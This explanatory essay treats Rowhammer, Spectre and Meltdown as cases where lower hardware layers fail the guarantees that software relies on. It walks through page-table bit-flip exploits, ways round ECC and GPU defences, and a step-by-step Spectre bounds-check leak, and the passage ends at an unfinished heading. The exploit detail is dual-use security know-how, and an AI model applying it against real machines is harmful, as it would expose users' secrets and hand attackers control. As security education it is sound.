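# Spectre, Rowhammer and hardware side channels as failures of abstraction-layer guarantees

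## What one layer of a computer promises to the next

Engineers build computers in abstraction layers. Each layer describes the machine at one level, hiding the details of the level below and offering a simpler set of operations, so someone can write a spreadsheet program without knowing what a transistor does. Each layer has a specification, a written statement of what it will do for whatever people build on it. Two attacks on ordinary hardware, Rowhammer (described in 2014) and Spectre (2018), undermined programmers' confidence in the lowest layers. Rowhammer changes data in memory locations it doesn't write to, and Spectre reads secrets through work that the processor has already discarded. Both got past protections that correct software relied on, but how they did so depended on what the lower layers had promised.

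At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019), the computer scientist Andrew Myers said that layering is a way to manage complexity and needs some kind of contract between layers, because the designers of each layer rely on the layer below to meet its contract. John Manferdelli, who moderated the panel, added that most people in the field lack a systemic knowledge of how hardware and software fit together, and software designers mostly trust the manufacturer.

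### From the application down to the memory cell

When a banking application shows a customer her balance, it promises that the figure is right and that other customers cannot see it. She never learns where the figure is stored or how it reaches the screen.

The programmer wrote the application in a language where the balance is, say, the seventh entry in a list. The language hides that the list is a run of numbered memory locations with unrelated data on either side. Many languages guarantee that a request for an entry beyond the end of the list will fail. Without that check, the program would return whatever lay next in memory.

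The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, lies under the language and shares one machine among many running programs. It promises each program its own memory and hides the fact that all the programs' data sit in the same chips. The operating system does not check each read itself. *CAn't Touch This* (2016), a paper on defences against Rowhammer, points out that memory protection depends on hardware, in most cases the processor, that stands between programs and physical memory.

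The operating system and the application both reach the processor as a stream of instructions. The instruction set architecture, or ISA, defines the processor as programmers see it by specifying its instructions and their results. Most commercial processors today use the x86 or ARM instruction set. A typical instruction copies the number at a given memory address into a register, one of a few storage slots inside the processor. The ISA guarantees that the register receives the right number, and that a program's instructions take effect as if the processor ran them one after another.

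The microarchitecture, the circuits and hidden state that carry out a chip's instruction set, works on dozens of instructions at once and predicts which ones will come next. It also stores recently used data in caches, small memories close to the processor. Reading data takes a few clock cycles if it is in a cache and may take hundreds if it has to come from main memory, according to *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026). None of this appears in the ISA, and the chip's designers may change it from one model to the next.

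Main memory, the bottom layer, consists of DRAM chips, which hold each bit, a 0 or a 1, as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge drains away, so the hardware has to refresh every cell many times a second. Memory promises that a location keeps its contents until a program writes to it, a rule so simple that people seldom write it down. *RowHammer: A Retrospective* (2019) states this promise as the requirement that access to one address should have no unintended side effects on data at other addresses. The programmer doesn't see the charge, the refreshing or which cells are neighbours.

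### Isolation

The customer's confidence that nobody else can see or alter her balance depends on isolation between programs. Isolation combines secrecy, which means that other programs cannot read a program's data, with integrity, which means that they cannot change it.

Secrecy and integrity can fail separately. On 3 January 2018, as news of Spectre and a related attack called Meltdown was breaking, Intel told investors that the new methods could "improperly gather sensitive data" but that it did not believe they could corrupt, modify or delete any. Rowhammer began as a failure of integrity, because it changed data. But an attacker who can alter the right data can sometimes go on to read confidential data too. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023), which reviews the nine years of work that followed his group's original paper, lists Rowhammer attacks that took control of whole systems and others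 that exposed confidential data.

Isolation depends jointly on the language's check on the list, the operating system's division of memory, the processor's enforcement of that division and the memory's ability to hold a charge. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) conclude in *RowHammer*, a summary of the 2014 paper, that two programs sharing a machine cannot be strongly isolated from each other unless every level of the stack is secure.

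### Why the instruction set leaves out time

An ISA specifies what each instruction does but normally not how long it takes. Omitting timing was a deliberate and very successful choice. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of six computer models whose performance differed by a factor of 50. The smallest moved data to and from storage 8 bits at a time, and the largest moved 64. IBM wanted customers to be able to run the same program on any model without changing it.

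In *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) used the word "architecture" for the machine as the programmer sees it, as distinct from the physical machine that the engineer sees. They defined compatibility to mean that a valid program would run on every model that had enough storage and the right devices, provided that its logic did "not depend implicitly upon time of execution". A program could still use time explicitly, for instance by testing the machine's timer. If the manual had fixed the duration of each instruction, IBM could not have sold a slow, cheap model and a fast, expensive one under the same manual. In their definition, they treated timing as a threat to compatibility and did not mention that it might reveal a secret.

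Later instruction sets kept this arrangement. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes the traditional ISA as a purely functional contract, which lets designers speed up a chip however they like as long as registers and memory end up as if the instructions had run in sequence. That freedom led to decades of faster processors that still run old programs.

Reineke's mathematical version shows how complete the omission is. He treats the ISA as a function that takes the visible state of the machine (registers and memory) to the next visible state, one instruction at a time. The microarchitecture is a second function, which works on a larger state, the visible part together with the hidden part (caches, predictors and so on), and moves forward one clock cycle at a time. The chip correctly implements the ISA if two conditions hold:

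- at the moments when instructions complete, the visible states form exactly the sequence that the ISA prescribes;
- between those moments, the visible state does not change.

Neither condition covers the number of cycles between one completed instruction and the next. Reineke gives the example of a small processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one. The shortcut is legitimate, but if the divisor is secret, anyone who can time the division can learn whether it is one of those two numbers.

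### Broken promises and unstated properties

A layer can fail its users in two ways. In the first, a broken promise, the layer does not do what its specification says. Rowhammer is an example, because repeatedly reading some rows of memory changes data in a neighbouring row, which no interpretation of what memory is supposed to do allows. In the second, an unstated property, the layer meets its specification, but users relied on something the specification never covered. The division shortcut and Spectre are both of this kind. Intel said in its 2018 statement that the affected devices were "operating as designed" and denied that the cause was a bug or a flaw. Intel had a commercial reason to say this, but the computer architect Mark Hill, who had no product to defend, described Spectre in much the same way in *Technical Perspective*, his introduction to a paper on the attack. He wrote that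 computer scientists believed the leaking computer to be correct because its implementation followed its ISA. However, he thought the ISAs themselves were inadequate for protecting information.

Relying on unstated properties is normal. Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, observed that users of an interface depend not only on its written contract but also on its running in a reasonable time, and that what counts as "reasonable" is usually "not documented anywhere". If each of six layers takes 50 per cent longer than is reasonable, the top layer is more than ten times too slow, even though no layer has violated its specification. Security specialists make similar assumptions. Lau and colleagues mention HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, which assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, although on some processors the time varies.

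The two kinds of failure call for different responses. An engineer can find a broken promise, at least in principle, by testing the layer against its specification, and can repair it by making the layer comply. Such testing cannot reveal a property that the specification leaves out, because the layer passes. Somebody has to add the property to the specification or stop relying on it.

Whether a failure counts as a broken promise also depends on the layer. Spectre leaves the ISA's written guarantees intact but breaks the isolation that the operating system promised its users. A higher layer's promise can depend on a property that the layers below never guaranteed.

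### A password check that gives only correct answers

A small example shows how much can leak through an unstated property. Suppose a password consists of eight lower-case letters, and a program has to answer "yes" if a guess matches it and "no" otherwise. The obvious program compares the guess with the password letter by letter, starting with the first. It stops and answers "no" at the first mismatch, or answers "yes" if all eight letters match.

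This program meets its specification for every possible guess. Someone who sees only the answers has to try up to 26^8 = 208,827,064,576 combinations, because each "no" rules out only one.

Now suppose the attacker can time each guess, and the password is "kestrels". The guesses "aaaaaaaa", "baaaaaaa" and so on fail after one comparison, until "kaaaaaaa" fails after two and takes slightly longer. The attacker has found the first letter in at most 26 guesses. She keeps the "k" and tries each letter in second place, where "keaaaaaa" takes longer than the others. She continues in the same way to the eighth letter, which she knows is right when the password is accepted. The whole search takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, about a billion times fewer than before. Real measurements are noisy, and she might have to time each guess a thousand times to be sure of the difference, but that is still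 only 208,000 attempts.

The duration of the check is a side channel, a physical by-product of a computation from which someone can infer a secret. Here the software is at fault, because it runs more instructions for a better guess on any ordinary processor. A programmer can rewrite it to check all eight letters every time, but whether every guess then takes the same time depends on the chip, because the ISA does not guarantee it.

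Something very close to this happened in the 1970s. *Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975), a set of informal MIT teaching notes, describes a time-sharing computer that checked passwords letter by letter and stopped at the first error. A user placed his guess in memory so that the first letter was at the end of one page (a fixed-size block of memory) and the rest were on the next. He waited until the system had moved both pages to slower storage, submitted the guess, and then timed a read from the second page. If the read took microseconds, the page was already back in memory, so the check must have reached the second letter and the first was right. If it took milliseconds, the first letter was wrong.

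Lampson tells a similar story about the Tenex operating system, except that the attacker needed no clock. He left the second page unassigned, so a correct first letter produced an error report about the missing page, while a wrong one produced the usual refusal. Tenex allowed 128 different characters, and this method found a password of *n* characters in 64*n* tries on average, compared with 128^*n*/2 for blind guessing. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of roughly 36 quadrillion. The designers had built in a three-second delay after each wrong password to slow guessers down, but over 512 tries it adds less than half an hour. Everything the attacker used, including the error report, was a documented feature, but nobody had noticed what the features did in combination.

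### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson had set out the general problem ten years before, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he calls a service, on confidential data, perhaps to calculate her taxes. She has to let the program read the data, so ordinary protection against unauthorised reading does not help her. She wants confinement, which means that the service cannot pass anything on to its owner.

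Lampson lists ways a service could leak a user's data to the service's owner. Most crudely, it could write the data to a file the owner can read or send the owner a message. It might also encode a few bits in the bill. If the system forbids one program to write a file while another is reading it, the service can open and close a file in a prearranged rhythm, and a second program can pick up the signal by testing whether the file is busy. Or the service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the machine measures the changes in the system's speed. Lampson credits these last two examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. He introduced the term "covert channels" for paths like the last one, meaning those "not intended for information transfer at all". Such a channel may be noisy and slow, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as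 the service has some effect on the system, however small. Saltzer's notes report an experiment in which one program signalled to another at about one bit per second by accessing or not accessing a shared page of memory.

In a covert channel the sender wants to communicate. Side channels are more worrying because an honest program can leak secrets just by doing its job, as the password check did. The remedy is much the same for both. According to Lampson, the operating system has to find every channel and block it, if necessary by slowing programs down or making unneeded disk accesses to hide the real ones. He thought a trustworthy system was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much can leak. Computer scientists later gave the name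 noninterference to the stricter goal that what an observer can see does not depend on the secrets at all.

Lampson also noticed that a service can harm its customer in two ways, and that one is harder to detect. The customer has a wrong answer in front of her and can complain about it, but she will generally have no sign that the service has leaked her data.

People now offer similar assurances about language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing. When a menacing or deceitful speaker appears in a model's output, they call it "only a fictional character". Does anything in how these models work guarantee that such a character can do no harm, or is its harmlessness another property that people rely on but no specification covers?

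## Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

Memory can keep its contents only if activity in one cell doesn't disturb the charge in nearby cells. That became harder to ensure as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them more tightly. By 2010 they were selling some chips in which a program that repeatedly read its own data could change data it had no access to.

### From a charge to a bit flip

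A DRAM cell has a capacitor that holds charge and a transistor that acts as a switch. The cells form a grid. A wire called the wordline controls all the switches in a row. The cells in each column share another wire, which leads to a strip of circuits called the row buffer. A block of rows with its own row buffer is called a bank and might contain 32,768 rows of 8 kilobytes each.

A memory chip cannot read one cell on its own. Reading a byte takes four steps:

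1. The memory controller, usually a part of the processor, raises the voltage on the wordline of the row that contains the byte. Engineers call this activating the row.
2. The cells in the row pass their charge to the row buffer, which works out the value of each bit and immediately restores the charges.
3. The processor takes the byte from the row buffer. If it then needs another byte from the same row, the buffer can supply it without a new activation.
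4. Before the controller activates another row in the same bank, it lowers the voltage on the wordline and clears the buffer.

DDR3, the main memory standard when Rowhammer research began, guarantees that a cell holds its data for at least 64 milliseconds between refreshes, so the controller refreshes every row within that time. A refresh is electrically the same as an activation, because in both the row buffer reads the weakened charges and restores them to full strength.

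Raising and lowering the voltage on a wordline makes some cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster. One activation causes no error, because the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program makes the controller activate the same row hundreds of thousands of times before that refresh, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that the row buffer misreads it. The refresh then restores the cell to the wrong value, leaving the bit flipped. Researchers call the repeatedly activated row the aggressor and the damaged row the victim. The aggressor keeps its own data because every activation recharges its cells.

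### The 2014 measurements

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that a short loop can flip bits in the memory of ordinary computers without writing to memory or needing special privileges. The loop reads an address X and an address Y, removes both from the cache so that the next reads go to memory, and repeats. X and Y lie in different rows of the same bank, so each read forces the controller to close one row and activate the other. On a machine with an Intel Haswell processor, the loop flipped 22,871 bits in a 2 GB memory module over two runs, one with the memory full of 0s and one with it full of 1s. On an AMD machine, it flipped 59. A second loop that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open and every read came from the row buffer.

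The team then tested 129 modules from three major manufacturers on its own equipment and produced errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most sensitive module showed errors after only 139,000 activations of a row within one 64-millisecond window. At the team's usual rate of one activation every 55 nanoseconds, a row can receive about 1.14 million in that time, so an attacker needs only about an eighth of that number to cause an error in this module. In the worst case, one in every 1,700 cells could flip.

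The errors were also fairly predictable. They occurred mostly in the two rows next to the aggressor, and in ten repeats of the test on three modules, over 70 per cent of the affected cells flipped every time.

Kim and colleagues could not say exactly how the charge escapes. The changing voltage on one wordline might partly switch on the transistors in the next row, or charge might flow through accidental bridges between cells. The physics is still unsettled, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) finds gaps and inconsistencies between models of the device and experimental results.

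### Why this is a broken promise

The DDR3 standard requires the memory controller to leave at least about 50 nanoseconds between activations of the same row and to refresh every row on time. If the controller does both, the chip must hold its data for 64 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues followed both rules, but some cells in the victim rows still lost their data, so the chips did not meet their own specification.

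Rowhammer corrupts the data itself, whereas the division shortcut gives the right answer and leaks information only through its timing. Kim and colleagues name two rules that Rowhammer violates: a read should not modify data at any address, and a write should modify only the address it is meant for. Careful programming does not help the victim much. A programmer can avoid dividing by a secret number, but the program that owns the victim row may not have executed any instructions while its data changed.

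Manufacturers' tests could miss this violation of the written specification, even though manufacturers had known about disturbance between cells since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and screened for it. One published test, already called "hammer", wrote to each cell only a thousand times, less than one per cent of the 139,000 activations needed to cause errors in the most sensitive module. Looking for unusually leaky cells would not have found the problem either. In each of three modules, Kim and colleagues identified about a million cells that lost their data soonest without refreshes, and at most 700 of those were also Rowhammer victims.

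A manufacturer might reply that no memory row can withstand unlimited activations of its neighbours, and that the standard should have said so. LPDDR4, a standard for mobile memory, partly addresses this. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing on the blog of Google's security team Project Zero, note that it includes a figure for how many activations a row can safely undergo before its neighbours need a refresh. If a chip with such a figure loses data because the controller exceeded it, the controller is at fault and the chip has met its specification. For the layers above, this changes only who is to blame. The machine still breaks the ISA's guarantee that a program reading an address gets the value last stored there.

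### From a stray bit flip to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could use the bit flips to take over a computer, but they didn't demonstrate it. Seaborn and Dullien did so the following year by attacking page tables.

Programs access memory through virtual addresses, not physical ones. For each program, the operating system keeps a page table that records where each page of virtual addresses lies in physical memory, and the processor uses this table to translate every access. On the machines in question, a page is usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). A program cannot reach a physical page that none of its table entries point to, which is how the operating system keeps programs apart. Only the operating system may write to page tables, but they are stored in the same DRAM chips as programs' data.

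Each page-table entry is 64 bits long, and bits 12 to 51 hold the address of the physical page. Suppose an entry maps one of a program's pages to the physical address 300 MiB. Bit 20 represents 2^20 bytes, or 1 MiB, and it is 0 because 300 is even. If Rowhammer flips it to 1, the entry now contains the address 301 MiB. The program uses the same virtual address as before, but the processor fetches data from 256 pages further on, in a page that may belong to another program or to the operating system. The processor still checks whether the program has permission, but it reads the permission bits from the same entry, and they have not changed, so it allows the same kinds of access as before, now to the wrong page.

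The effect depends on which bit flips. Flipping bit 12 moves the mapping by one page, while flipping bit 51 would move it by 2^51 bytes, which is useless to an attacker because it is far beyond any laptop's memory.

Access to one random page is of little use, so Seaborn and Dullien wanted the altered entry to point to another page table. A program that can write to its own page table can give itself access to all of physical memory. Their program first hammers random pairs of addresses in a large block of its own memory until it finds a flip in a useful position. The same cells tend to flip again, so hammering those addresses later is likely to repeat the flip. The program then maps one file into its virtual memory thousands of times, which forces the operating system to create thousands of page tables. Filling 3 GB with page tables took about three seconds on their test machine. Partway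 through, the program releases the page containing the vulnerable cell, and the operating system very probably reuses it for one of these tables.

The program hammers again. If an entry in the victim row changes, the new entry most likely leads to another of the program's own page tables, because page tables now fill most of the memory. The program cannot see the flip, but every page of the file starts with a marker, so it looks for a copy where the marker is missing. That copy no longer leads to the file. If it leads to a page table, the program can write any entries into that table. Seaborn and Dullien used this access to write their own code over the start of *ping*, a standard Linux utility that ran with administrator ("root") rights.

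Seaborn and Dullien tried a simpler hammering test on 29 laptops and saw flips on 15, though they warned that the sample was too small to be representative. They also escaped from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely. Native Client inspected a program's instructions before running them and relied on them staying the same. A bit flip could turn an approved instruction into one that inspection would have rejected. Their program could use 13 per cent of the possible flips in the instructions they targeted.

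### Refreshing the right rows

More frequent refreshes give cells less time to leak. But to prevent bit flips in the worst modules, Kim and colleagues would have had to cut the refresh interval from 64 milliseconds to 8.2, which would have raised the share of time memory spent on refreshes from between 1.4 and 4.5 per cent to between 11 and 35 per cent. Manufacturers were unlikely to accept that, and a smaller increase in the refresh rate may only slow an attacker down. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in under five minutes. After a firmware update, which they guessed had raised the refresh rate, it took almost 40 minutes.

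Kim and colleagues proposed PARA, a method with less overhead that refreshes only the rows near those being activated. Whenever the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour is not refreshed during *N* activations is (1 − *p*/2)^*N*. With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 100,000, that is about 2 in 10^22. The method needs no record of past activations, and in simulations with a higher *p* it slowed programs by an average of 0.2 per cent. But the controller needs information about which rows are physically next to each other, which manufacturers did not disclose.

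The margin also shrinks as memory becomes more sensitive. In 2026, researchers measured thresholds as low as 12,300 activations on graphics cards. If *p* stays at 0.001, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 470 that a neighbour is not refreshed, and an attacker can try many times a second. Raising *p* to about 0.008 would restore the original margin.

From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers built a different defence, target row refresh (TRR), into the chips. TRR detects rows with many activations and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers exploited this limit. The TRRespass attack (2020) activated the aggressor rows together with a larger set of decoy rows. If a chip can track four rows, for example, and a program activates twenty in turn, most of them go untracked.

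Each activation used on a decoy is one that could have disturbed the victim. Blacksmith (2022) reduced this loss by activating the aggressors more often than the decoys and timing them to avoid the defence. It flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4 memory.

### Correcting the errors afterwards

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside each block of data so that it can repair bit flips after they occur. The usual scheme can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. Three wrong bits can produce the same check result as a single wrong bit elsewhere in the block, in which case the hardware flips a bit that was correct and doesn't report that the data is corrupt.

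Kim and colleagues had already found in 2014 that ECC would not be enough. In one 2 GB module, 9,709,721 words of 64 bits contained a single flip, which ECC could correct. Another 181,856 contained two flips, 2,248 contained three, and 18 contained four. An attacker needs only one suitable word, but she has to avoid double flips while searching for it, because they can crash the machine. She can avoid them by finding the vulnerable cells one at a time. A cell flips only when it holds a charge, so storing the opposite value keeps it from flipping while she tests the cells nearby. Once she has found three in the same word, she stores data that lets all three flip together. Researchers broke ECC on DDR3 servers with ECCploit (2019) and on DDR4 servers with ECC.fail (2025).

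DDR5 chips have built-in error correction and defenses against hammering. ZenHammer (2024) and Phoenix (2025) still caused bit flips in them, again by activating aggressor rows more intensively than decoy rows.

### Graphics cards in 2026

A graphics card, or GPU, has its own memory, usually a kind of DRAM called GDDR. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first bit flips on an Nvidia card. Nvidia then urged customers to switch on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). ECC slows the card by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of its memory, and some cloud companies left it off.

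Three attacks made public in April 2026 worked on graphics cards without ECC, and all three targeted the card's page tables. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row. Both this attack and GeForge, by another team, let an attacker go on from the card's memory to the computer's main memory. Both needed the IOMMU to be off, because it limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

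Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, got past the IOMMU too. Nvidia's software keeps a card's page tables in regions of 2 MB, the first of which lies far from any user's data, where hammering cannot reach it. The attackers therefore had to fill that region so that the software would create another among their own pages. The obvious method would have taken 256 GB of memory, but they found one that needed only 1 GB. They also had to know when a new region appeared. They used a side channel to find out, timing their own memory requests, which took longer when the card had to move data out to make room.

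Once the attackers controlled the page tables, they stole secret keys from a cryptographic library running on the same card. They also altered data that Nvidia's kernel driver trusted because it was supposed to come from the card. The IOMMU permitted these writes because the card was allowed to make them. Bugs in the driver then gave the attackers root access to the whole machine.

In August the Toronto group followed this with GPUThor. Earlier attacks on graphics cards had activated aggressors and decoys roughly equally. Reading the aggressors more often did not help, because the card merges repeated reads of the same row into one. Lin and colleagues found that the card usually does not merge reads from separate groups of threads, so they divided the reads among several groups. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, and they timed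 the hammering around those moments. Each aggressor received up to 6.6 times as many activations as in the earlier attacks.

The GPUThor paper compares the number of flips on the same model of card, an RTX A6000, with ECC off:

| Attack | Bit flips per GB | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on? | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
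| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes, after a triple flip | Yes |

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. When the team enabled ECC and hammered four banks of the A6000, they got 94 double flips, which the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip. The card misidentified the triple flip as a single error and changed a fourth bit while trying to correct it. Nothing crashed, and the attack could then proceed as in GPUBreach.

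Even the double flips were usable. The card detects them and shuts down all running programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and until then a program can keep using the corrupted page table. The team calculated in advance where a corrupted entry would lead and placed another page table there. They could then change that table and overwrite the record of their own privileges in main memory in less than a millisecond. The card crashed shortly afterwards, but they still had root access. This version of the attack works only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in suitable positions.

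The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack worked on all four models in the study with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000. The team rented the other three from a cloud company that gave them no way to switch ECC on. With ECC off, they found double flips on all three and triple flips on the A5000. The attack caused no flips on the cards they tried with other types of memory, or on newer cards with the same type. This is encouraging, but testing can prove only that a machine is vulnerable, not that it is safe, as Seaborn and Dullien wrote about their laptops.

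### What an attacker must already have

In all these attacks, the attacker starts by running her own code on the target machine, and she does not need administrator rights. Seaborn and Dullien needed only an ordinary Linux account, and GPUBreach needed only permission to run programs on the graphics card. Researchers have also hammered memory from JavaScript, which browsers run automatically when someone opens a web page.

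She also needs susceptible chips, some knowledge of how addresses map to rows, and time. With ECC off, GPUThor took about a minute from start to finish. With ECC on, the team spent four days finding suitable cells before an attack that took less than two minutes, and they had the machine to themselves. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could crash the A6000 about once an hour just by hammering it.

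### Counting every activation

Kim and colleagues dismissed a separate counter for every row in 2014 because a system has millions of rows, but designers have since returned to the idea. Per-row activation counting removes the limited tracker that decoys overwhelm, and Lin and colleagues list it among the defences that could stop GPUThor, along with stronger error correction. Nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow graphics cards or how much of their memory it would use. Counting activations also doesn't cover every kind of disturbance. *PuDHammer* (2025) describes a related effect, RowPress, in which a row that stays open for a long time can flip bits in its neighbours, and a counter does not record how long a row stays open.

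A defence can also create a new leak. Refresh management, another protection against Rowhammer, gives a memory chip extra time to refresh threatened rows when a bank has been busy. *Not so Refreshing*, a 2025 paper on graphics memory, showed that this feature can be used as a side channel.

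## Spectre and Meltdown: reading secrets through discarded work

Unlike Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown leave data intact but reveal it to programs that should not have access to it. Both attacks exploit work that a processor starts early and then discards. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which a program can detect by timing memory accesses.

### Caches and predictions

A processor can read data much faster from a cache than from main memory. A modern Intel processor typically has three levels of cache. It usually has several cores, each of which can run its own program. Each core has two small caches to itself, and all the cores share a larger third one. A cache holds data in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually of 64 or 128 bytes, so when a program reads one byte, the processor copies the whole line around it into the cache. A read that finds its data in the cache is a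 hit, and one that has to go to main memory is a miss.

Anyone who can time a read can tell a hit from a miss, and this can reveal what other programs have been doing. In the Flush+Reload technique, the attacker and the victim share memory, such as a code library. The attacker removes one line of it from the cache with an x86 instruction made for this purpose, lets the victim run, and then times a read from that line. If the read is fast, the victim has used the line. Without such an instruction, the attacker can push the line out by reading a lot of other data, because the cache has limited room.

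Processors also try to avoid waiting for conditions to be evaluated. An *if* in a program becomes a branch, an instruction after which execution continues in one of two places depending on a condition. If the condition depends on a number still on its way from memory, the processor could stand idle for several hundred cycles. Instead, it uses a branch predictor, a circuit that records how recent branches turned out, and continues along the likelier path. This is called speculative execution. Before it starts, the processor saves a copy of its registers. If the prediction was right, it keeps the results and has saved the waiting time. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, and the program runs hardly any slower than if the processor had waited.

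In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) call the instructions run on an abandoned path transient. The processor can run many of them before it abandons the path. On one laptop, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions inserted between the *if* and the line that leaked the secret. The processor undoes the effects of transient instructions on the registers but not on the caches. Designers had assumed that abandoned paths didn't affect security, because the processor always reversed their results.

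### Leaking a byte with the value 75

The bounds-check attack, also called Spectre v1, works on code of a very common kind:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The number x comes from outside, perhaps from another program. The first line checks that array1 has an entry x. The second line looks that entry up, multiplies it by 4,096, and uses the product as a position in array2. (Kocher and colleagues' first example multiplies by 256. The 4,096 comes from their JavaScript version.) Suppose array1 has 16 one-byte entries, so the valid values of x are 0 to 15. A byte can have 256 values, so array2 occupies 256 × 4,096 bytes, or 1 MiB.

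The same program also holds a password, and the attacker wants a letter of it. The letter is a capital K, which computers store as the number 75. If array1 begins at address 10,000 and the K is at address 12,500, then "entry 2,500 of array1" is the K. The check on the first line is there to prevent exactly this kind of request. The attack gets past it in seven steps:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid numbers, such as 3 and 7. The check succeeds every time, so the branch predictor comes to predict success.
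2. She removes array1_size and array2 from the cache. The K has to be in the cache, but if it isn't, a failed first attempt will bring it in.
3. She calls the code with x = 2,500. The processor needs array1_size for the comparison and has to fetch it from main memory. In the meantime it follows the prediction and starts on the second line.
4. It adds 2,500 to 10,000, reads the byte at address 12,500 and gets 75. This takes only a few cycles, because the K is in the cache.
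5. It multiplies 75 by 4,096 and requests the byte at offset 307,200 in array2. The cache has no copy, so the processor begins to fetch that line from memory.
6. The value of array1_size arrives. It is 16, so the check fails. The processor restores its registers and carries on after the *if*, and y keeps its old value. But the line at offset 307,200 is now in the cache.
7. The attacker times a read at offset 0 of array2, then at 4,096, at 8,192 and so on up to 1,044,480. Of the 256 reads, only the one at 307,200 is fast. She divides by 4,096 and has her 75.

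The multiplication is needed because a cache stores memory in whole lines. Without it, all the values from 64 to 127 would typically fall in the same 64-byte line, and the attacker would learn only that the secret was in that range. To read the next letter of the password, she repeats the procedure with x = 2,501.

For the last step, the attacker must be able to read array2. If she can't, she can call the code again with a valid x and time the call. If that entry of array1 is also 75, the second line's data is already in the cache and the call tends to finish sooner. She can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret from each call, much as she did from each timed guess in the password check.

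Kocher and colleagues' unoptimised demonstration program read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Microsoft Surface Pro 3, or a megabyte in under two minutes. They found the vulnerability in several generations of Intel processors, in AMD's Ryzen and in phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" also describes a JavaScript version of the attack that read private memory from the Chrome browser running it. JavaScript has no instruction for clearing the cache, so the script pushed old data out by reading about 2,000 addresses spaced 4,096 bytes apart. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the script used a second thread to count down in shared memory and used the count as a clock.

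### Branch-target injection

The bounds-check attack needs a victim whose code contains suitable lines after a check, but branch-target injection, or Spectre v2, can work without them. It exploits indirect branches, which jump to whatever address a register or memory location contains. Programs use them often, for example to call a function in a library whose position changes each time the machine starts. If the address is slow to arrive, the processor predicts it from the branch target buffer, a table of recent branches and their destinations, and continues speculatively from the predicted address.

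An attacker can put an address of her choice into that table from her own program. On the Intel chips that Kocher and colleagues examined, the predictor matched branches by the low-order bits of recent jump destinations, regardless of which program had made the jumps. The attacker imitates the victim's pattern of jumps in her own memory and ends it with a jump to the chosen address. It doesn't matter what her own memory contains there. When the victim later reaches its indirect branch, the processor speculatively runs the code at that address in the victim's memory.

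The attacker chooses an address where the victim has a gadget, a few instructions that happen to read a secret and touch a cache line that depends on it. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on Windows with a small program that computed a hash of a secret key and the contents of a file, then called the system function Sleep to pause. During that call, two registers held data from the file, which the attacker could write. In ntdll.dll, a library of system code that Windows programs share, the team found two consecutive instructions that could serve as the gadget. The first read from an address that depended on one register and added the result to the other register. The second read from the address given by that sum. By choosing the file's contents, the attacker controlled which secret the processor read and which part of the cache it touched, and could then read the victim's memory.

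Older attacks also strung together fragments of a victim's code, but they needed a programming error, such as a missing bounds check, to get started. With Spectre, according to the paper, "correctly-written software is vulnerable".

### Meltdown

Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, in which the processor starts later instructions before earlier ones have finished. It involves no branch prediction and no code in the victim. At the time, operating systems commonly listed the memory of the kernel, their privileged core, in every program's page table and relied on permission bits to keep ordinary programs out. A program that tried to read kernel memory caused a trap, in which the processor stopped the program and handed control to the operating system. On the affected Intel chips, however, the instructions after the forbidden read could use the forbidden value before the trap took effect.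 The processor then discarded those instructions, but they had already had time to mark a cache line, as in step 5 above.

In Meltdown, the attacker's own instructions read memory that she has no permission to read. In Spectre, a process (a running program with its own page table) transiently reads only memory that it is permitted to read. One repair therefore could not fix both. The KAISER patch against Meltdown removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from the page table while an ordinary program is running, so the forbidden read cannot fetch it. The patch has no effect on Spectre, because a victim's page table has to include the victim's own secrets.

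### Was it a processor bug?

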